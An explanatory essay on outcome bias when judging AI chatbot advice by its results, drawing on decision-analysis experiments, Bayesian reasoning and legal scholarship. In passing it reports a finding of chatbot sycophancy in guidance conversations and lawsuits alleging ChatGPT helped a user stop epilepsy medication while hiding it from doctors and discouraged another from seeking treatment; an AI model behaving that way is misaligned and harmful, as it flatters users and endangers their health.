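# Outcome Bias in Judging AI Advice by How Things Turned Out

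## What makes advice good, and where luck enters

Outcome bias is the tendency to give a result more weight than it deserves as evidence of how good a decision was. It also affects how people judge advice. A patient who follows a doctor's recommendation and recovers has some reason to think well of the doctor, but the recovery may have had more to do with the nature of the illness than with the recommendation. The same problem arises when the recommendation comes from an AI chatbot.

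Advice is a recommendation about what a particular person should do in a particular situation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, made a similar distinction in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), counting "Should I…?" questions and excluding requests for facts. The result, or realized outcome, is what happened after the advice. The evaluator is the person or AI model that judges the advice, such as the user, a developer or a court.

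Advice quality, also called ex-ante quality (from the Latin for "beforehand"), is how good the advice was, judged by what the adviser knew or could have found out by asking when giving it. Luck is the part of a result that advice quality does not explain. A fall in a share price has causes, but if nobody could have found them out when the advice was given, the fall counts as luck in judging the advice.

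Decision analysts, who study how to choose under uncertainty, have long kept quality and result apart. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, for whom a decision is "a bet" whose quality depends on the stakes and the odds. One of their own cases concerns a 55-year-old man with a heart condition and chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have the operation die from it. If doctors recommend the operation to 100 such men, about eight will die, and those eight will have had the same recommendation, on the same facts, as the other 92. If it was good advice for the survivors, it was good advice for the men who died. (The volunteers in the experiment mostly knew this in principle and still rated the decision lower when the patient died.)

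Baron and Hershey allow results an indirect role. They distinguish between what only the decision maker knows, what only the judge knows, and what both know. Only the judge knows the result, so it cannot have informed the decision. But a judge who has no record of what the decision maker knew may reasonably treat a disaster as a clue that something was wrong beforehand. Someone judging a chatbot's advice often has a written record of the conversation, and so needs that clue less.

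For an AI system, "knew" covers the contents of the conversation, whatever the system retained from training, and anything it could look up. The words "or could have found out by asking" add facts the user hasn't mentioned. A user who asks about a painkiller, for example, may not think to mention a blood thinner. If the system recommends a drug without asking about other medicines, the advice is poor, even if the user takes no other medicines and comes to no harm.

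### From a question to a result

Suppose a 55-year-old woman asks a chatbot how to divide her pension savings between bonds and shares, which tend to grow faster but swing more widely in value. Luck can affect the size of her pension at several points after she asks.

A woman asking a chatbot about her savings gives her age and the size of the pot, but leaves out that she will need part of the money in five years to help her son buy a flat. A single question would have brought this out, so if the chatbot doesn't ask, the omission counts against its advice. She also doesn't mention that her employer will close her office next spring, because nobody has told her. No question could have revealed that, so its effect on the result is luck. Both kinds of gap are common. OpenAI notes in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that people's health information is scattered across patient portals, apps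 and wearable devices. A record may also still list a medication that the patient has stopped taking. When users ask about a quarrel with a partner, the chatbot has only their side of the story.

The system's recommendation could also have come out differently. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a pension experiment in which two frontier models (the most capable AI models of their day) produced substantively different portfolios from identical information. Even a single model can give different answers to the same question, since chatbots usually choose their words by a weighted random draw. The user's manner matters as well. In conversations where people sought guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in 18% of those where the user pushed back against Claude and in 9% of those where the user did not.

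Whether this variation counts as luck depends on what the evaluator is judging. For the saver it is luck, because she happened to open one app and not another. Someone evaluating the particular recommendation she received shouldn't excuse it because of this variation. To evaluate the whole system, they have to consider the full range of answers it might give to her question.

Next she acts on the advice. Suppose she holds 80% in shares and the chatbot recommends 50%. In the pension experiment, the typical participant who changed anything made only about half of the recommended adjustment, and also made changes unrelated to the advice. Adjusting by half would leave her at 65%. Participants who wrongly believed that their first portfolio was better than the recommended one revised as much as the others did, but less of their revision went in the advised direction. The experiment was a one-time,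 hypothetical exercise.

Other experiments differ on how much AI advice influences people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of the participants who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 75% later reported following its advice, though their well-being did not improve. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants thought AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but made much the same donations as people who had received no advice. The tasks were very different, and the 75% was self-reported, whereas the donations were decisions with real incentives. In either case, an evaluator who sees only the result does not know how much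 the advice influenced it.

The last factor is how markets perform. With 65% in shares, the saver loses about a fifth of her pot in a year when shares fall by 30% and bonds are flat. If shares rise by 20% instead, she gains 13%, even though the conversation was the same. The pension experiment found no detectable effect of AI advice on risk-adjusted performance, which is return in proportion to the risk taken, but the advice did change how much risk people took and of what kind. So if a chatbot steers a saver towards more shares, she will look clever in a rising market without having a more efficient portfolio.

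### Good and poor advice, good and bad results

Since quality and result can come apart, there are four ways they can combine.

Good advice with a good result is the easy case. A man tells a chatbot that a mole has changed shape. The chatbot urges him to see a dermatologist within the week, and the dermatologist removes an early cancer.

Good advice can also precede a bad result. A woman asks whether to apply for a job she wants and is qualified for. She is told to apply, with suggestions for her letter, but someone else gets the job. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* uses a rejected job application to make the same point and adds a useful test, which is whether the applicant would apply again if another appealing job came up. The applicant would, so bad luck is no reason to change the advice.

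Poor advice with a good result is harder to spot because people rarely look for it. A user asks a chatbot about putting his whole emergency fund into one company's shares. The reply calls it a bold move and includes no questions about his debts or job. The shares double, and he recommends the chatbot to his friends. Similarly, Baron and Hershey remark that commissions of inquiry do not usually look into policies that turned out well.

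A pending lawsuit, if its allegations are true, is an example of poor advice with a bad result. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT helped her plan to cut her seizure medication, lamotrigine, from 400 milligrams a day to nothing within weeks, and encouraged her to keep the plan from her doctors, according to Business Standard's *Chinese parents sue OpenAI over daughter's death linked to ChatGPT advice*. Her neurologist said he would never have recommended stopping a drug that was controlling her seizures. The claims are unproven and contested, and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court when IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* appeared. The company has said that she used an older model, since withdrawn. Such advice would be poor because of facts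 available beforehand, namely that she had long-standing epilepsy, the drug was working, and no doctor was involved. It would have been just as poor if she had come through unharmed.

### How often luck hides the better advice

An invented example shows how often the quality of advice fails to match its result. A user wants their back pain gone within six weeks and could follow either of two pieces of advice. Advice A works 70% of the time and advice B works 60% of the time. Given everything anyone could know beforehand, A is better.

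Suppose 100 people follow A, the better advice, and another 100 follow B. On average, 30 of the first group will fail and 60 of the second will succeed. If A counts as good advice and B as poor, an evaluator who judges advice only by whether it succeeds will mislabel about 90 of the 200 cases, or 45%.

It might seem that the trouble lies in judging each piece of advice alone, and that a direct comparison on the same person would settle things. Ordinarily nobody can make that comparison. As the ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016) puts it to managers, the only results anyone sees are those of the chosen alternative. But suppose it were possible to try both pieces of advice on the same case, independently, so that the success of one had no bearing on the success of the other. The chance of each combination is then the product of the separate chances:

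| | B succeeds (60%) | B fails (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds (70%)** | 42% | 28% |
| **A fails (30%)** | 18% | 12% |

A does better in 28% of cases, B does better in 18%, and they tie in the remaining 54% because both succeed or both fail. Even in this experiment, which no real evaluator can run, the worse advice would look better in 18 of every 46 cases where the results differ, or 39%.

The 39% figure assumes that the two pieces of advice succeed or fail independently. Two pension portfolios in the same market rise and fall together, and this shared luck makes them easier to compare. At the extreme, B succeeds only in cases where A also succeeds, so A does better in 10% of cases, B never does, and 90% are ties. One piece of advice can also tend to work where the other fails, as when two remedies suit different causes of back pain. At that extreme, A does better in 40% of cases and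 B in 30%, so the worse advice looks better in 43% of the cases where the outcomes differ. A's lead is 10 percentage points in every version, because cases where both succeed add equally to A's 70% and B's 60% and cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

Luck matters most when the options are close. If A succeeded 90% of the time and B 30%, and their outcomes were independent, B alone would succeed in 3% of cases and A alone in 63%. The worse advice would then look better in fewer than one in twenty of the cases where the outcomes differed. Much everyday advice is probably closer to a choice between 70% and 60%, since people seldom need to ask when one option is plainly hopeless. A ten-point gap hardly shows in one case, but it is worth having because A would produce 100,000 more successes than B among a million users.

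### The scale of AI advice and the people who judge it

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, by OpenAI's count of July 2026. In Anthropic's sample of about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026, some 38,000, or 6%, sought personal guidance, mostly on health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and money (11%). They included questions about medication doses, infant care and immigration, and some users said they had turned to AI because they could not get or afford a professional. Users are the first to judge the advice. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report for the Pew Research Center that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. In *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), a survey by the British price-comparison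 firm Uswitch, 23% of AI users said that incorrect chatbot advice had caused them a real problem. Respondents had to decide for themselves what was incorrect, and a bad result could easily lead them to that conclusion. Among developers, OpenAI rates the advice itself, scoring health answers against rubrics that physicians help to write, while Anthropic proposes to follow up with people after they have received guidance and learn about real-world outcomes. In July 2026 a Florida man, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI over replies that, he alleges, discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening clot in his lung, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Because such suits start from an injury, courts rarely see equally poor advice that did no damage.

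## How much a single result should change the verdict

A court that hears of an injury has some reason to suspect the advice that came before it. The strength of that reason depends on what the court already knows about the advice and how often good advice is followed by a similar injury.

### What an evaluator can learn from a result

Baron and Hershey distinguish actor information (known only to the decision maker), judge information (known only to the judge) and joint information (known to both). Suppose a man describes his back pain to a chatbot, which recommends six weeks of exercises, and he still hurts afterward. His message and the chatbot's reply are joint information, because the evaluator can read both. His continuing pain is judge information. If the chatbot learned in training roughly how often such exercises work but left this out of its reply, that is actor information.

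Baron and Hershey allow a result two indirect uses.

A judge can treat the result as a clue to actor information, which is what the decision maker knew and the judge doesn't. A judge who doesn't know what odds the decision maker saw may reasonably suppose the odds were worse if things ended badly than if they ended well. The result is most useful when there is a lot of this information, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead the judge about it. But a result is not evidence of the decision maker's utilities, meaning how much they valued each possible result. The man's continuing pain cannot show whether the chatbot took proper account of his wish to avoid surgery.

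The other use of a result is to inform later decisions of the same sort, as Baron and Hershey illustrate with playing cards. Someone can learn about the proportion of red cards in an unknown deck by drawing a few, but learns nothing by drawing from a deck they know is ordinary and putting each card back. In Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment, participants imagined a fellow student choosing between an ordinary deck and a "mystery deck" of unknown composition on behalf of both of them, and each would win $20 if the card was red. If every mix of red and black is equally likely, a red card from the mystery deck raises the chance of red on the next draw from 50% to about 67%, and a black card lowers it to about 33%. A student who draws black from the mystery deck and then switches to the ordinary one has therefore chosen sensibly, while one who draws red and then switches has given up an advantage.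 Participants nevertheless tended to put more trust in the student who had won.

Neither card shows whether the student was right to try the mystery deck. Likewise, if the exercises fail for one patient after another, a developer has good reason to change what the chatbot recommends next, but the earlier recommendations were poor only if the system could have known the failure rate when it made them.

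### Putting a number on it

The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the advice was good divided by its probability if the advice was poor. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes one multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose one chatbot always recommends advice A from the back-pain example, which works 70% of the time, and another always recommends advice B, which works 60% of the time. An evaluator knows that a patient used one of them, thinks each equally likely, and hears that the patient's back still hurts. Failure is 30% likely with A and 40% likely with B, so the likelihood ratio is 0.75. The odds that the patient used the better chatbot fall from 1 to 1 to 3 to 4, which lowers the probability from 50% to 43%. Equivalently, if 100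 patients use each chatbot, the advice should fail for about 70 of them, about 30 of whom followed A.

The table gives the same calculation for other results. The rows on serious harm assume a different pair of advisers, one whose sound advice leads to serious harm 1% of the time and one whose unsound advice does so 20% of the time.

| Result | Probability with the better adviser | Probability with the worse adviser | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it was the better adviser, starting from 50% |
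|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 43% |
| One success | 70% | 60% | 1.17 | 54% |
| Seven successes in ten | 26.7% | 21.5% | 1.24 | 55% |
| Serious harm | 1% | 20% | 0.05 | 5% |
| No serious harm | 99% | 80% | 1.24 | 55% |

Seven successes in ten matches the better adviser's long-run rate, but the evaluator is hardly surer than after a single success. The worse adviser also gets exactly seven in ten about one time in five, and the three failures cancel most of the evidence from the seven successes.

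Serious harm is twenty times as common after unsound advice as after sound advice, so one case raises the probability that the advice was unsound from 50% to 95%. The absence of serious harm is much weaker evidence. Four in five people who get the unsound advice avoid serious harm, so a good result raises the probability that the advice was sound only from 50% to 55%.

These figures all start from 50%, which is a strong assumption. If instead only 1 piece of advice in 100 is unsound, then among 10,000 users, 100 receive unsound advice and 20 of them come to harm, while 9,900 receive sound advice and 99 of them come to harm. Of the 119 people harmed, 20 had unsound advice, or 17%. An injury that would nearly convince an undecided evaluator that the advice was unsound would therefore leave an evaluator who starts from 1% fairly confident that it was sound, though still with good reason to read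 it again.

An evaluator who already knows the odds, as when drawing from the ordinary deck, has no reason to revise them after one result. If the evaluator is certain that the patient used the chatbot that recommends A, the patient is one of the 30 in 100 for whom A fails, and his bad back is no evidence against the recommendation.

The severity of a result affects the calculation only through the ratio of how often that result follows unsound advice to how often it follows sound advice. If a fatal complication follows 1% of sound recommendations and 1.2% of unsound ones, a death raises the probability that the advice was unsound from 50% to about 55%. Baron and Hershey accept that people may reasonably punish worse consequences more heavily, partly because severity is often a clue to negligence and heavy punishment may set a clearer precedent. But they treat that as a question about blame,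 separate from how good the thinking was.

The law-review essay *Hindsight Evidence* gives the same rule for legal cases, that a bad result counts as evidence to the extent that it is more likely under the facts one party alleges than under the facts the other alleges. *The skewing effect of outcome evidence* describes a debate among legal scholars about how well juries follow this rule. Behavioural economists hold that people who know of an accident systematically overestimate the chance that someone was at fault, and some would raise the threshold for liability to compensate. Rational choice theorists reply that these people are simply updating as Bayes' rule requires. Both accounts could fit the same jury's behaviour, since a correct update and an excessive one go in the same direction. Evaluators can also update too little. *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes* (Peecher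 and Piercey, 2008) reports evidence of both outcome bias and its reverse in how people judge auditors.

### When the evaluator can read the conversation

A transcript turns much of the actor information into joint information, since it records what the user disclosed and what the system asked and recommended. But it often leaves out the odds. A reply that such exercises "usually help" fits a success rate of 60% as well as one of 70%, and an evaluator who can't tell which rate the advice was based on may reasonably let one failure count for the few points the table allows.

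When a chatbot states its odds, an evaluator has less to infer. If it wrote that 70% of people with this kind of pain recover with these exercises, and the figure comes from good trials, one failure does not count against it. But the figure may be wrong. Suppose the chatbot called a plan 99% safe, and the evaluator thought it equally likely that the evidence supported only 80%. The user then came to serious harm. As in the earlier calculation, the chance of harm was 1% if the chatbot's figure was right and 20% if the lower one was, so the evaluator should now be 95% sure that the chatbot overstated the plan's safety.

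Web pages that the system read but did not mention are also actor information, unless the judge is a developer who has a log of them. That developer can learn less from a bad result than the user can, and has less excuse for judging by it. Baron and Hershey describe a related error, in which judges know everything the decision maker knew but stop believing that they do once they hear the result. Someone who has read the full record and still feels that the chatbot must have known better needs evidence from the record to support that feeling.

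The philosopher Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that a result can be informative even to someone who has all the decision maker's evidence, because it is often hard to tell what a body of evidence supports. In one of his examples, a person has raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write down one step of the statistical analysis. One way of writing it gives someone exposed to the chemical a 99.9% chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If the person then learns that someone exposed got the cancer, they would naturally conclude that the first way was right.

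Hedden supports this with a symmetry in probability. If learning that the evidence strongly supports a claim should make someone more confident of the claim, then learning that the claim is true should make them more confident that the evidence strongly supported it. He considers the objection that an ideal reasoner would already know what any evidence supports and so would have nothing to learn from the result. He doubts that even an ideal reasoner could be certain what the evidence supports, and adds that people who aren't ideal reasoners would still be right to take the result into account.

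His argument fits chatbot transcripts well. A user without medical training may read the whole conversation and still not know whether the symptoms pointed to something serious, so a later diagnosis is evidence of how the chatbot should have interpreted them. A specialist who reads the same transcript can judge the symptoms directly and learns much less from the diagnosis. Two people can therefore reasonably change their minds by different amounts after seeing the same transcript and result.

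Hedden does not say how much a result should change the verdict. He says that his defence of hindsight is partial, and that people may revise too far, or for reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. Gerken (2024) replies in *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias* that psychologists often recognise the principles behind Hedden's argument and design their studies around them, and that ample evidence of both biases remains. This seems right about experiments like Baron and Hershey's, where participants learn the exact odds, and so have no hidden evidence to guess at or difficult inference to make, but still rate the decision by its result. It is less clear for a jury with a thick file on a railway derailment, one of Hedden's own cases, because a long-serving railway employee knows things that no briefing can convey.

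### Is judging by results a bias?

Before Hedden, psychologists had argued over a similar question. Lipshitz, in *Either a medal or a corporal*, gave officers in the Israel Defense Forces four versions of one military decision. In two, the decision maker obeyed orders, and in two he disobeyed them to do what the situation called for. Each choice succeeded once and failed once. The officers considered the successful decisions better justified, although the same choices had been made in the versions that failed.

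Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research for failing to establish that judging by results is a bias at all. The objection grows out of their earlier paper, which stressed that a judge who uses the result may be using it as a clue. One study they discussed there concerned a nurse who leaves a bed rail down. When the patient fell out of bed, people judged a fall to have been more probable beforehand. That could be hindsight bias, or it could be a fair guess that the patient had been restless, which the nurse would have known but the description left out. An experiment can't establish hindsight bias without ruling out that kind of guess.

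Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, answered that this criticism rested on "a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent". Affirming the consequent is the fallacy of concluding A from B because A implies B. Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it rained, because someone may have washed it. The probabilistic version would be to reason that poor decisions tend to end badly, this one ended badly, so it was probably poor.

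The charge of fallacy is a fair warning to judges. If only 1 piece of advice in 100 is unsound, and unsound advice is twenty times as likely as sound advice to cause an injury, then after an injury the advice is still 83% likely to have been sound. A judge who concluded from the injury alone that the advice was probably unsound would be committing the fallacy. But a judge who concludes only that the advice is more likely to have been unsound than it seemed before is reasoning correctly. Hershey and Baron's objection requires only that, so they have the stronger argument on this point.

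Lipshitz also argued, persuasively, that researchers can study how people judge decisions by their results without settling whether doing so is a bias. In *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, Lipshitz and Barak tested whether failures affect evaluations more than successes do, and whether results matter more when the norms governing a decision conflict. Both questions can be answered without deciding whether the officers in the study were irrational. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) prefer the neutral terms "outcome effects" and "hindsight effects" for most purposes, and reserve "bias" for cases where people give the result too much weight. They found that people who thought the Games a success also thought better of the decision to hold them in London, and left open how much of this was reasonable.

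Anyone who wants to correct the ratings has to return to the question of bias. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, accepts that hindsight bias probably affects legal decisions, but says scholars have not separated it from the rational use of results. He divides the rational use into two steps. The judge first uses the result to estimate the risk, then uses that estimate to infer what the other person believed. A judge who infers too much at either step will be too hard on the defendant, but one who refuses to take the steps ignores evidence. For this reason, Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013), in *The outcome effect*, ask for ways to help evaluators use the relevant information in a result without misusing it.

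For the patient with the bad back, one failure should lower the probability that the chatbot is the better one from 50% to 43%. An evaluator who drops to 20% is treating failure as four times as common with the worse chatbot, when it is only a third more common. Lipshitz's approach would record the 30-point fall, but showing that 7 of those points were justified and 23 were not requires the likelihood ratio.

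## How knowing the result changes people's ratings

People seldom know the likelihood ratio in real cases, but an experimenter can avoid this problem by designing a case in which the result justifies no change in the rating. Baron and Hershey tried to do this in their five 1988 experiments by giving volunteers everything the decision maker knew.

### The 1988 experiments

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), where 0 meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good. The cases included the bypass operation that kills 8% of patients, in two versions that differed only in whether the man lived or died. When his physician had made the choice, the students gave it an average of 0.85 if he lived and −0.05 if he died.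 Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points.

Each student rated both the success and failure versions of a case, which were separated in the list. Many said they remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which probably shrank the effect. The two ratings were equal in 46% of pairs, higher for the success in 44%, and higher for the failure in 9%.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the result, but all four rated the successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

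A second experiment, with 41 students and a wider scale from 30 to −30, found gaps of four to five points for the surgery cases. It also included a medical test that was not worth doing. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to start treatment at once only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray detects 80% of such cancers but gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women like her, 50 have the cancer and the X-ray finds 40, but it also flags 190 healthy women. A positive X-ray would raise her chance of cancer only to 17%, so the result cannot change what the physician does.

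The students rated skipping this useless test at −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. They rated ordering it at 16.8 if she was healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. Knowing the result changed their ratings by several points, but misunderstanding the test changed them by much more, so an evaluator who ignores results can still be badly wrong about the advice.

In the medical cases, students may suspect that the physician knew more than the 8% figure. For the third experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore gave 40 students a set of gambles and told them to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled each one, which left no hidden facts to guess at. In one gamble, a man can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. The students rated his choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Over the four gambles of this kind, the gap averaged 9.9 points,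 about twice as large as in the surgery cases.

The man also learned what the option he turned down would have paid. When he took the $200, the students rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. On average, a bad result for the rejected option raised ratings by 5.0 points, half the effect of the money he actually won or lost. Evaluators of medical advice rarely learn how the rejected option would have turned out, but share prices are public, and a saver who decides against a share on a chatbot's advice can watch its price rise for years.

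The fourth experiment is the closest to advice. The patient could not decide and asked the physician, who knew that the patient would accept the recommendation. Other staff operated, so a death could not reflect on the physician's surgical skill. The 29 students rated the decision and then predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, imagining that patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. Baron and Hershey set aside the ratings of anyone who said that results should count. The remaining ratings were still higher after successes, by 2.9 points for the decision and 3.4 points for competence. These effects are small for such long scales, and in one of the six pairs of cases the average competence rating was slightly higher after the death.

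In the first four experiments the same person saw both endings, which might have hinted that the ending mattered. In the fifth, which used the mystery deck, each student saw only one. The 111 students, from Baron's class on thinking and decision making, stated the price at which they would let a fellow student choose for them, once before learning of any choices and once after. When the fellow student had won with the mystery deck first, 13 became more willing to let that student decide and 1 became less willing. After a loss, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half of the students did not change their price.

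### A larger replication

Samples of 20 to 111 students at one university are weak evidence about people in general. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. They preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data so that they could not adjust them afterwards to fit the results. Each participant read one version of the story and rated the decision on the original scale from 3 to −3.

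| Year | Who chose the operation | Average rating if the man lived | Average rating if he died | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1988 | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2023 | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| 2023 | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, and conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. In 2023, *d* was 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. In 1988, it was 0.53 and 0.21, but Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing the two years' results directly because each person in 1988 rated both versions.

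The gap in raw scale points also grew, partly because of the study's design. Someone who reads only one version has no earlier answer to repeat. Participants also had to pass four comprehension checks before rating the decision, and one question was whether the operation had succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn attention to the result or suggested that it should matter. They used only one scenario, which may be unusually strong.

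People who read that the man had died still rated the decision as right on average, but less firmly. Neither study included a group that was not told the result, so the studies can't show how much of the gap in ratings comes from extra credit after a success and how much from blame after a death.

After giving their ratings, participants said whether they should take the outcome into account. Only 44 people, about 6%, answered "definitely not" or the next point on the scale. Those 44 showed the bias too, with an average of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death (*d* = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.08). The group is small, and the size of its bias is correspondingly uncertain. (The discussion section of the paper describes these 44 as people who thought outcomes important, which reverses their answers.)

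The 44 fell short of a standard they accepted, but the other 94% are harder to interpret. In 1988 almost all of the eight students said that results should not count, whereas the average answer in 2023 was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Participants may have been defending the rating they had just given. Some may have taken "the outcome" to mean the possible outcomes, which anyone should weigh. Or most people may believe that a decision's outcome is part of how good it was. If so, their ratings depart from decision analysts' standard but not from their own, and a reminder to ignore luck would first have to change their standard.

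### How hindsight bias adds to outcome bias

These experiments showed evaluators the odds. In everyday life evaluators have to estimate or remember them, and knowing the result can distort those estimates and memories too. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events and asked how probable different endings had been. According to Baron and Hershey, people who knew the ending gave it a higher probability than people who did not, even when he asked them to answer as though they did not know. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, cite polling research with the same pattern. The day after an election, voters remember their predictions as closer to the real result than they actually were.

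Hindsight bias distorts people's estimates of how likely an outcome was, while outcome bias distorts their judgment of the decision itself. Either can occur without the other. A woman whose job application fails may show only hindsight bias, deciding that she never had a chance but still thinking she was right to apply because she lost nothing by it. The students who read that 8% of bypass patients die showed only outcome bias. They had no need to estimate the risk, but they still rated the decision lower when the man died.

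When hindsight bias and outcome bias both occur, they push ratings in the same direction. Suppose a chatbot recommends exercises to a man with back pain. The exercises work 70% of the time, but the chatbot doesn't state the odds. An evaluator who hasn't heard the result guesses 70% and gives the advice 70 points out of 100. If she hears that the man still hurts, she may decide that the exercises only ever had a 55% chance of working and lower her score to 55. She may then take off another 10 points just because he is in pain, which leaves 45. Hindsight bias accounts for 15 of the 25 lost points, minus the small drop that one failure would justify. If the chatbot had written "about 70% of people recover", the first error would have been harder to make, but not the second.

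It is unclear how large outcome bias and hindsight bias are together in real evaluations. Baron and Hershey thought hindsight bias would probably distort ratings of decisions, so they held the odds constant to exclude it. Lefgren and colleagues describe an experiment in which mock jurors considered a malpractice suit against a therapist with a potentially violent patient. Knowing the result changed the jurors' views of both what the therapist should have known and what the therapist should have done. In the study of nurses who left a bed rail down, by contrast, people who thought a fall more probable did not hold the nurse noticeably more responsible than others who had read the same ending. That suggests the result affected blame directly as well as through the odds, although responsibility is not the same as the quality of a decision.

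### Why results influence people

The simplest explanation of outcome bias is that judging by results is usually a sensible habit, and people keep to it where it does not apply. Some students in the fourth experiment said that an outcome indicates how well someone made the decision. The gambles also support this explanation. If the students had only been making reasonable guesses about hidden facts, the bias should have shrunk when a roulette wheel decided the outcome and there were no such facts to guess, but it grew. The explanation is hard to refute, though, since almost any effect of a result could count as applying the habit too widely.

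Baron and Hershey tested another explanation more directly. A death during surgery may draw attention to the risk of death and make it seem a stronger argument against operating. In the second experiment, the students rated the importance of several arguments, such as the chance that the operation would kill the patient. If attention explained the bias, they should have given more weight to the arguments for the decision after a success and to the arguments against it after a failure. They did so for operations the physician had chosen. For operations the patient had chosen, and for the cancer test, the ratings of the arguments hardly changed, although the ratings of the decisions did. In the gambles, the weight of the arguments shifted with what the man won or lost, but not with what he had passed up. Attention therefore explains part of the bias at most, and Baron and Hershey say they cannot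 account for the difference between physicians and patients.

In the replication, some participants explained their ratings by objecting on ethical grounds, mostly because the physician had made a choice that belonged to the patient. This objection applies equally whether the patient lives or dies. Yet in the physician's case, 29 people gave ethical reasons after a death and 16 after a success, in groups of almost equal size. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a bad result prompts people to look for faults that were there all along.

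Regret theory holds that people compare what they got with what the other choice would have given them. This explains the effect of the rejected gamble. If the wheel would have paid $300, the man who took $200 missed out on $100, and evaluators seem to hold that against him. It is less clear how regret affects the ratings. The arguments that the students weighed were regret comparisons, such as that $200 is worse than winning $300. If regret worked by making such comparisons seem more important, the students' ratings of the arguments' importance should have changed with the result of the rejected gamble, but Baron and Hershey found no significant change.

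People may also treat luck as a personal quality. One student in the fourth experiment wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Baron and Hershey suggest that this belief may also explain why, in an older study, people who picked their own lottery number were less willing to sell the ticket than people who were given one. The fifth experiment fits this explanation, since students wanted a lucky card player to choose for them again. So does a study cited by Aiyer and colleagues, in which the results of risky investments affected people's trust in financial agents even though chance determined the results. All of these findings could also reflect a general habit of rewarding success, and Baron and Hershey say they did not test the belief in luck directly.

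Aiyer and colleagues looked for their own explanations of the bias. Participants who read that the man had lived were somewhat more likely to think that most people would have chosen the operation, which seemed to account for about 15% of the bias. This analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to it in advance. Participants' views on how responsible the decision maker was and how much results should count did not help explain the bias.

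### Doctors who know the field

Students and online volunteers have little practice in judging medical decisions, so specialists might do better. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Cooper (1992), in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, reports from a talk by Cheney that each reviewer saw only one version of a case. The reviewers used their own sense of prudent practice to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

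The share of ratings that were "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. Severity made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs.

The large shift in verdicts does not necessarily mean that each reviewer's beliefs changed as much. If many reviewers were close to the line between appropriate and inappropriate care, a small change in belief would have changed their verdicts. Some of that change may also have been reasonable, because a case summary leaves things out, and a permanent injury could suggest that a problem went on for longer than the summary stated. Unlike Baron and Hershey, Caplan and colleagues did not give their reviewers exact odds, so their figures show how strongly severity affects expert reviews but not how much of the effect is bias.

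Cheney reported in a talk that pairs of reviewers who read the same insurance claims agreed only slightly about the care when the injury was temporary, but their agreement was fair to good when it was permanent. Cooper notes that the higher agreement may come from the general tendency to judge care more harshly after a permanent injury. Agreement between experts is less reassuring when they may share a bias.

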